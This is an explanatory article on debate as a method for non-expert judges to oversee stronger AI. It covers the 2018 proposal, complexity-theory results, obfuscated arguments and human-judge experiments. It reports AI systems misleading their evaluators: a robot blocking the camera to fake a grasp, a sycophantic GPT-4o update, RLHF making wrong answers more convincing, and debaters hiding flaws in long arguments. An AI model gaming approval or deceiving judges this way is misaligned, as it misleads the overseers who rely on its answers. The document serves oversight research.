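# Debate as a way for non-expert judges to oversee stronger AI

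## What debate between AI systems is meant to do

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict to train the systems, or a user can rely on it to accept or reject an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to a field now known as scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training although human judges have limited skill and time. The judge of most interest is a non-expert, someone who could not reliably answer the question alone.

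### Approval and correctness

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This makes the chatbot more accurate only if the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, it gets better at producing answers that the raters mistake for right ones.

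A bad camera angle can be enough to mislead human judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead fooled the people scoring it by placing its manipulator between the object and the camera. A commercial case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among the likely causes. The update combined several changes, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. But the users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their approval, even though some of its expert testers thought the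 model felt slightly off.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more agreeable at the expense of truth. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, let r be the reward for that answer, and let β stand for how hard training pushes toward reward. For small β, the change in how often the model endorses the belief is approximately

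β × Cov(A, r),

where the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given before this training. Agreement with the false belief therefore rises if agreeing answers earn more, on average, than correcting ones. Since r comes from people's comparisons, a bias in the people can become a bias in the model. A model that already corrects the user every time is safe from the effect, because it produces no agreeing answers for the training to favour.

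Experimental evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead their evaluators is weaker. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's answers under a time limit, before and after RLHF. Approval rose while correctness barely changed, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long story and 18 on programming tasks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code. It cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of examples the model could not have known the answer, and the reward model was never given the story. After they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training in the one set-up they re-ran. They did not repeat the tests on people,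 and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Without the story, the reward model in the faulty version could only reward arguments for sounding right, and training produced such arguments.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks that a person can demonstrate from tasks that a person can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, and a second AI system could help by pointing them out. Because that criticism and the reply to it may also be faulty, Irving and colleagues propose letting the two systems continue the exchange until it reaches a point that a person can decide. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before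 a jury.

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but decided against it because the two could then earn the reward by agreeing on a consistent lie. A developer can use a single model as both debaters, just as the builders of superhuman Go programs had a model play against itself.

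In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, to test whether a debater with a false answer can win. In these experiments, the honest debater is the one arguing for the correct answer and the dishonest debater is the one arguing for an incorrect answer, regardless of what either believes.

Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory and a small image experiment, but they treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical matter. The reason to expect it is that a false answer has to be consistent with everything else the judge can check. They illustrate this with a game in which two people see a photograph that the judge cannot see, and one of them has to lie about whether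 it shows a cat or a dog. If the honest player points out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but must then explain why there is no green above or below it. The liar needs further lies to support the first, and the opponent chooses which details to challenge. When OpenAI staff played the game informally, the honest player usually won.

Judging between cats and dogs is easy, however. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias, so a sound refutation may not change the mind of a judge who believed the false answer from the start. A judge may also fail to follow the refutation, or still believe one emotionally moving point after the opponent has shown that another was misleading. Whether the claim holds can therefore depend on the judge. Even where it holds, training might not make the debaters honest or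 keep them honest. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies for lack of practice, and so make lying a winning strategy again.

### One debate, from question to reward

Suppose a judge with no training in statistics must say which of two hospitals, North or South, gives patients the better chance of surviving a certain operation. She has a one-page table. One debater answers North and the other answers South.

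The debater for North points out that 905 of its 1,000 patients survived, against 728 of 1,000 at South. The debater for South replies that 900 of South's patients were severe cases, compared with only 100 of North's. Among severe cases, 70% survived at South and 50% at North. Among mild cases, 98% survived at South and 95% at North. The debater for North objects that South's own surgeons graded the cases and could have marked patients as severe to excuse the deaths. The debater for South directs the judge to a note under the table, which states that ambulance crews graded the patients before they reached either hospital, and North's debater has no further answer.

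The judge might never have realized on her own that the headline figures were misleading, but she can understand a footnote, and she decides in favor of South. The debater for South receives a reward of 1 and the debater for North a reward of −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that in future debates it is more likely to say what the winner said and less likely to say what the loser said. If the headline figures had persuaded the judge, the rewards would have been reversed, and training would have made the model more likely to argue from a misleading total.

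### Training a system and trusting an answer

In the 2018 design, the judge's verdict is a training signal. Once training ends, the model can answer questions without a debate. Judging every training debate would take a lot of human time, so Irving and colleagues suggest that people judge some of them and that a model trained to predict their verdicts judge the rest.

A single wrong verdict does little harm here, and random errors partly cancel out over many debates. Errors with a pattern are worse, because debaters can learn the pattern. Accepting a wrong answer is also worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

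Someone deciding whether to act on one particular answer, by contrast, needs the verdict on that answer to be right, and a good average over thousands of other debates gives her little assurance of that. She also usually faces a single model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens her situation to consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer, the judge may question it, and nobody argues the other side.

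Buhl and colleagues combine the two uses in a plan for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Debates over the agent's answers and actions continue after deployment, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the verdicts. The plan can only limit how often the agent goes wrong, so they propose it only for work where a few errors cannot do great damage. It also needs judges who reward correct answers reliably enough, debaters that do not hold back winning strategies during training, and some protection against obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. Buhl and colleagues think nobody could yet use this plan to make a strong case that an AI system is safe.

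### How a judge can be weaker than the debaters

If the judge in the hospital example cannot see the table, her handicap becomes hidden information, and the debaters help her mainly by telling her what the table contains. For this to work, she must be able to trust at least some of what they show her. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where argument cannot usefully settle how the coin landed if nobody ever reveals it. Some experiments with hidden texts give the judge evidence she can trust by letting debaters present verified quotations.

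If she has the table but never learned the clinical codes it uses, she lacks the knowledge to read it. A debater can explain the codes, but she then has to decide whether the explanation is true, and both debaters sound like doctors. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues worked on this problem at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes their search for ways evaluators could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves.

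A judge can also read and understand every entry and still not see how one hospital could do better than another with both groups of patients but worse overall. She has all the facts but can't make the inference on her own. She needs somebody to lead her through it, and she has to tell a valid step from one that only looks valid.

Hidden information is the easiest of these to arrange in an experiment. Irving and colleagues say they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" because the systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people. In their image experiment, the debaters saw a whole handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. But while quoting the decisive line of a text solves the problem for a judge who could not see that line, it does little to help a judge who already could.

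Later results support this. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman, Shah and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges. On questions about a text hidden from the judges, they answered more accurately with debate than on their own. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from them. Elasky and colleagues similarly conclude that some of the gain from debate in earlier experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking, since the advantage shrank once the judge could read the passage.

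The judge's strength also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. The cooperative format led by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge model, while debate led by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. These figures come from one pair of arguing models, so they are better evidence that the ranking can change with the judge's strength than of the strength at which it changes.

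### What to compare a debate with

If a judge gets 70% of verdicts right after a debate, the debate may have helped a great deal or not at all. To find out, experimenters ask the judge the same questions under other conditions, the simplest of which is answering without help.

Consultancy is the more demanding comparison, because it separates the value of opposition from the value of hearing a capable AI explain itself. The way consultancy is set up can affect the result. In many experiments the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge hears a skilled argument for a false answer and no rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat this version on every task they tried. In open consultancy the AI defends the answer it chose, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the cleaner baseline. They compare it with proposer-critic debate, in which one AI gives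 an answer, another agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The critic is the only difference between the two conditions.

At the top of the scale stands an expert. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the usual design, known as sandwiching: a non-expert and a capable but possibly untrustworthy AI system work on questions for which an expert provides the reference. The expert's accuracy minus the judge's, on the same questions, is the accuracy gap. To express how much of such a distance a method closes, researchers compute

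performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

If the judge alone scores 50%, the expert 90% and the judge after a debate 70%, debate has closed (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or half, of the gap between the judge and the expert. A result of 0 means debate didn't improve the judge's score, 1 means the judge matched the expert, and a negative number means debate lowered the judge's score.

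The fraction of the gap recovered depends on the baseline. If the same judge had scored 60% after consultancy and the experimenters had measured from there, the same debate would have recovered only a third of the gap. The fraction is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the baseline and ceiling are close together. If they are 86% and 90%, a gain of two percentage points recovers half the gap.

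## How a judge can decide a question they could not answer

For a judge to do better than she would alone, a debate has to replace a question she cannot answer with one she can. Debaters usually do this by narrowing their dispute to a small part that she can check.

### Halving a dispute

Suppose a charity has received 1,024 donations and the judge has time to check only one receipt. One debater, the claimant, says the total is £51,300. The true total is £51,200, and the opponent objects. The rules require the claimant to state a subtotal for each half of the list. It gives £25,700 for the first 512 donations and £25,600 for the rest, and the judge checks that these add up to £51,300. The opponent then picks the half it says is wrong. In this case it picks the second, and the claimant splits that half into two groups of 256 and gives a subtotal for each. Every round halves the disputed list,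 so after ten rounds one donation remains. The claimant has already given a figure for it, say £150. The judge checks the receipt, finds £50, and decides for the opponent.

Choosing the subtotals cleverly would not have saved the claimant. Let e be the error in a claimed total, that is, the claimed figure minus the true one. Because the two claimed subtotals must add up to the claimed total, their errors must add up to its error:

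e = e₁ + e₂.

If e is not zero, e₁ and e₂ cannot both be zero, so at least one subtotal is false however the claimant divides the error. It may put the whole £100 into one half, spread it over both, or overstate one half by £300 and understate the other by £200. The same is true each time the claimant splits a false subtotal, so an opponent that always picks a false half arrives at a false entry. If the total is correct, an honest claimant can give true subtotals all the way down, and the opponent loses whichever half it picks.

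The judge has done ten additions and read one receipt, without knowing what the other 1,023 receipts show. She would have learned almost nothing if she had picked a receipt at random and found it in order. This receipt settles the question because the opponent, which is rewarded for defeating the claimant, chose the path to it. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a million donations would take 20 rounds.

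Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for the harder task of counting the primes below an enormous number. The judge adds and subtracts as the range shrinks, then tests one number for primality. Disputes in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI writing a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

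The ledger is an unusually easy example, though, because its total is just the sum of its entries. Many judgements require weighing several kinds of evidence against each other, and Irving and colleagues are unsure whether focusing on a single consideration gives the right result in those cases.

### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out how far this could go. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Complexity theorists consider such a program fast, unlike one whose running time doubles with every added character.

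When a single AI gives an answer with evidence and the quick judge checks the evidence directly, she can handle problems in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof she can check quickly. An example is whether a large number has a factor below a given limit. Finding the factor may be extremely hard, but checking it takes one division.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer with little memory can still run for a very long time, for instance by going through every number of a given length and storing only a running count of the primes. Finding the best move in a version of Go with a limited number of turns is also in PSPACE. How good a move is depends on every possible reply, every reply to that reply, and so on, and nobody knows a general way to compress these replies into a proof that a judge could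 check quickly. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists expect it to be larger, but nobody has proved this.

The 2018 theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a quick judge with whom optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many turns, produces the right answer. The proof is short because debate already has the same form as a standard definition of PSPACE. In a debate of two statements, the claimant can win if there is some statement x such that the judge accepts it whatever reply y the opponent makes. With more turns, the condition becomes

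∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, H is the judge's verdict (1 for the claimant), ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Complexity theorists had long known that every PSPACE problem can take this form with a quick H. Go gives the intuition. A beginner can't tell who is winning in a difficult position, but if two perfect players finish the game, she can count the score.

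### What the proof takes for granted

In the theorem, the judge can be chosen to suit the problem and applies her rule without mistakes. A human judge has to be good enough already. Irving and colleagues think there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the strength of the AI systems limits a debate, but leave open whether people are above it.

An example from Irving and colleagues shows why this is uncertain. Two debaters argue over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, and narrow the dispute to a single inference. She may be able to see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept, even if she doesn't know what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. The judge doesn't need to keep track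 of the whole debate, since the theorem also covers a judge who looks at a few statements at a time, but people who judge this way may make more mistakes.

The debaters in the proof have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real debaters must at least be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using the same model on both sides makes them roughly equal. The halving method can check a long simulation if each step has only one correct outcome, but if the steps are random, a dishonest debater can choose a series of individually plausible outcomes that lead to a result that would almost never happen.

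Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Within two years, the assumption of unlimited computing power had become the main difficulty.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The opponent in the charity example has to know which half of the list is wrong. Suppose it knows from a bank statement that the total is £100 too high, but cannot check the subtotals. It then has to guess in each round. If only one entry is false, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row.

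Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020), after finding that people arguing about physics questions could regularly produce such arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has so many steps and so few flaws that neither can find one.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false. To say which, it would need information about the factors that no known method can compute in a reasonable time.

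Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic for building such an argument. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second assertion is therefore false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is false, and someone who can't tell whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then split both assertions in a similar way using new statements. A true assertion splits into two true ones, and a false assertion into one true and one false, so ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false.

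If a 1,000-step argument has one flaw and a judge has time to check only 20 steps, picked at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. If she misses it, she sees 20 sound steps, just as she would if the whole argument were sound. If she initially thought a flawless argument and one with a single flaw equally likely, 20 sound steps should raise her confidence that the argument is flawless from 50% to only about 50.5%. She would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

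Being good at spotting fallacies rarely helps the judge, because she can recognise a step that doesn't support its conclusion only if she reads it, and in 98% of cases she never reaches it. The honest debater can't direct her to it either. It can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a correct argument. If she learned to reject long arguments because of this complaint, she would reject correct ones too.

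Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long, and a single error can ruin them, but the same can be true of an honest argument when an expert has to explain to a layperson what they would normally see at a glance. With RSA-2048, the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is so hard that failing to find the flaw is little evidence that there isn't one. In physics, an expert who has solved hundreds of problems may distrust an approach because it feels messy. That may be a good reason, but the judge cannot check it.

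Researchers had hoped that debate would let a judge verify arguments too long to write out. They concluded that, when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or still holds when a few of its steps are wrong. If an argument of 1,000 steps fails only when at least 100 of them are wrong, then checking 20 different steps at random will find an error in a failing argument at least 88% of the time. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems that debate can handle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins and occasionally make errors.

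### Writing the whole argument down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the hidden flaw by making one debater write out its complete argument. It treats the argument as a record of someone following written instructions, some of which call for a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is acceptable. The opponent names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find a real error by following the same instructions itself and comparing the results step by step.

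The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements does not depend on T. For example, people checking a contract would read the same number of sentences however long it was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

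This version assumes that a question put to a human always gets the same answer. Another version allows for disagreement by having the claimant attach a probability to each human judgement. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn. The claimant leaves out a study on the grounds that there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opponent disputes that probability, several people examine the study, and the claimant wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

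Small misstatements of probability could add up over a long argument, so the proof also requires that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ, for some fixed number K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol needs few of them when K is small. In an argument of 10,000 steps, a K of around 100 (the square root of 10,000) would be enough that the protocol no longer saves human judgements.

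All of this applies only to conclusions with a complete argument that people could check given enough time. It also takes human judgement as the standard of truth. If people would wrongly approve the disputed step, the protocol would accept it too, and a debater could steer the dispute towards such a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where judges are wrong about some questions as an open problem.

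### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, returns to using arguments that nobody writes out in full, but changes what happens when neither side can find the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. This repeats until the last claim is small enough for a human to judge.

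The prover earns most of its reward by catching errors in the estimates. The error in each round is measured by comparing the estimate for a claim with the value implied by the new estimates for its parts. The last comparison is with the human judgement instead. If the prover named the direction of the error correctly, it gains a reward proportional to the size of the error, and if not, it loses the same amount. The estimator gains or loses the opposite amount.

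Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false, which fits its view that the whole claim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, and the estimator gave it a 90% chance of being true, so the prover can exploit an error of only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. A flaw that neither side can locate therefore helps the estimator, rather than the liar as in the earlier protocol.

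Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, limit a dishonest prover's reward using somewhat more computing power than the prover has. The estimator needs a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims in a round, so the computing power required rises steeply with the number of subclaims, and that number has to stay small.

The opposite danger is that the estimator could bring down an honest prover's true conclusion by casting a little doubt on each of many true subclaims. To rule this out, the proof requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of those 400 at random removes the majority. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, while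 the majority is certain to be lost, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of 1,000 steps to be right, an error in one randomly chosen step overturns it. Each step then has a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

A prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument can get a positive expected reward against any estimator, however powerful. But if it can find only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects that argument even when the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so the researchers suggest checking proofs by computer and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

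The guarantee is that the rewards favour a prover that answers nearly all questions correctly, but any single verdict may be wrong. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the correct verdict.

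They picture a computation as a network of simple operations, called gates, that each turn two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, the output claimed for it and its two inputs. For a network of s gates she reads at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits, or 13 for a network of 1,024 gates. The main proof applies the same method to the judge's own work. One debater writes out the calculation by which she would have reached her verdict, and the other points to a mistake in it. For every problem that debate can decide in principle, the amount she has to read therefore grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

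The judge can't do much better. If she makes ℓ readings, and each can determine where she looks next, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places she could ever read, counting every path she might take. If the answer depends on every one of n bits, she needs at least log₂(n) readings, because with fewer there would be a bit that matters but that she could never read. Letting her choose places at random saves at most about three readings.

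According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge can decide a million-bit question by reading around 20 bits, which is close to the minimum. But by their formula, she may have to read 43 bits if a full check would take a circuit of a trillion gates.

Even 43 bits is very little, but this proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the faulty gate. It therefore gives no protection against obfuscated arguments. The debaters must also know the judge's rule exactly to write out her calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is something like a large language model, whose workings the debaters cannot use in this way.

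### Checking without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth. They study protocols in which a single untrusted AI answers a judge's questions. Cryptographers have powerful protocols of this kind for computations with exact mathematical definitions, but they fail when some steps rely on an outside source whose workings nobody can inspect, such as human judgement. Earlier work had also shown that no such protocol can cover all computations with such steps. If the result depends on every human answer, the judge has to check them all.

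Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem in one of two ways. The first is to require that the result stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The judge can then spot-check, and the number of checks grows roughly with 1/ε. If some questions depend on the answers to others, it also grows with the number of stages. The second is to require that the outside source have the form of a low-degree polynomial, in which case the judge needs only one query. Some of these guarantees hold only against an AI with limited computing power.

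Like stability, the first condition rules out arguments that a single wrong step can overturn. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could often meet this condition by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. Taking the majority answer would help when people make different mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one.

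## How accurate human non-experts are after a debate

Irving and colleagues left open whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. Most researchers who have tested this have used hard questions about a story. The judges are non-experts because they cannot read the story or have too little time to. People who have read it carefully supply the right answers.

### Two early trials without a benefit

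Arguments did not help judges in either of the first two trials, both from 2022. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Each question kept only the correct answer and a wrong one that tended to fool readers. Fourteen freelance writers wrote arguments of at most 500 characters for one answer or the other, added up to three short quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

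The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also had quotations for both answers, and on the rest they had the story, the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate when they had the quotations but not the arguments, and least accurate when they had only the story. Judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them.

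Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format needed replies, because each writer had argued without answering the other side. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a counter-argument to every argument. They picked the 16 best judges from a pilot with 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. When the judges had only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%.

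That difference is small enough to be chance, so the result is better interpreted as no effect than as harm. When the researchers changed the scoring so that it favored abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers about equally often with the arguments (13.3%) and without them (13.7%).

### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used harder QuALITY questions and gave the judge no direct access to the story. She saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop. In consultancy, one person argued for a randomly chosen answer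 and had twice as much space as each debater, so the judge could get as much text per round as in a debate.

The judge gave a probability for each answer, and her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she gave the correct answer at the end and t is the number of times she asked for another round. Leaving the time penalty aside, certainty in the right answer scores 0, an even split scores −1, and giving the right answer only a 10% chance scores about −3.3. Doubt is therefore much cheaper than a confident mistake.

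Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some of the questions were ambiguous, and Michael and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew the story would have matched the official answer only 92.5% of the time. Accuracy after debate was 8.5 percentage points below that estimate. The average score was −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a consultancy. By this measure, a judge in a consultancy would have done better on average by answering "50%" at the start.

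The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, about four months after the debates began, and the set of participants changed in the meantime. This weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy, and the researchers could only partly correct for it.

Michael and colleagues also replaced the human experts with GPT-4, and debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, often repeated quotations it had already used, and was a poor liar. An opponent who exposes lies adds little if the judge can already see through them. Judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for it, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one.

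### AI debaters that could argue

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from AI debaters a few months later. They again hid a QuALITY story from the judge. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round, and software checked every quotation against the story. The researchers selected 21 judges from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. Selecting them for accuracy would have required the right answers, which nobody would have in the situations debate is meant for.

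These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after a consultancy. Other people, who saw only the question and the two answers, were right 60% of the time on a separate set of 24 questions. Because the questions differed, debate's 28-point gain over unaided judges is approximate.

In earlier research, experts with unlimited access to the stories scored 89% on similar questions, and Khan and colleagues expected a higher score on theirs. Debate closed 97% of the gap between unaided judges and experts if experts would score 89% on these questions, or 70% of it if they would score 100%.

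Judges could also tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### More persuasive debaters

Debate would be a dangerous way to train AI systems if more persuasive debaters won more often with false answers. Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters more persuasive in two ways, without changing the underlying model. In "best-of-N" sampling, the debater writes several versions of its next argument, such as sixteen. A second model, which, like the judge, cannot see the story, rates how persuasive each version is, and the debater uses the highest-rated one. In "critique-and-refinement", another model writes several criticisms of a draft, the rating model picks the most useful one, and the debater revises the draft accordingly.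 The rating model does not have access to the correct answer.

The researchers built 20 debaters from four models in this way and had them play a tournament with an AI judge. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the probability that debater A beats debater B is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. Each debater got separate ratings for arguing for the correct answer and for the incorrect one. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the difference grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness thus gave more help to the side arguing for the correct answer.

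Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judges were more accurate when debaters had higher ratings, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. A consultant has no opponent to rebut its arguments for false answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that optimisation has more room to improve these arguments because developers' training leaves chatbots poor at defending false answers at first.

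However, these results come from AI judges. The evidence that they hold for people comes from a smaller test with 32 questions. Human judges in that test were less accurate after debates with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But those debaters were built on the weaker models Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, so the test can't show whether accuracy fell because they were less persuasive or because they were less capable in general. Human accuracy was also very similar with the two debaters even though their ratings were 139 points apart, which suggests that people and AI judges find different things persuasive.

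The judges' mistakes give some reason to expect that better debaters would help. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, typically missing a passage that would have settled the matter. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of mistakes in human debates to the same cause. Practice should make these errors rarer, but it would also improve the dishonest debater.

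### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the trial by Michael and colleagues had not read the science fiction stories they were asked about, so they had little reason to favor an answer at the start, and 91% began with a probability between 45% and 55%. Belief bias is a bigger danger outside the laboratory, where judges often have opinions to defend.

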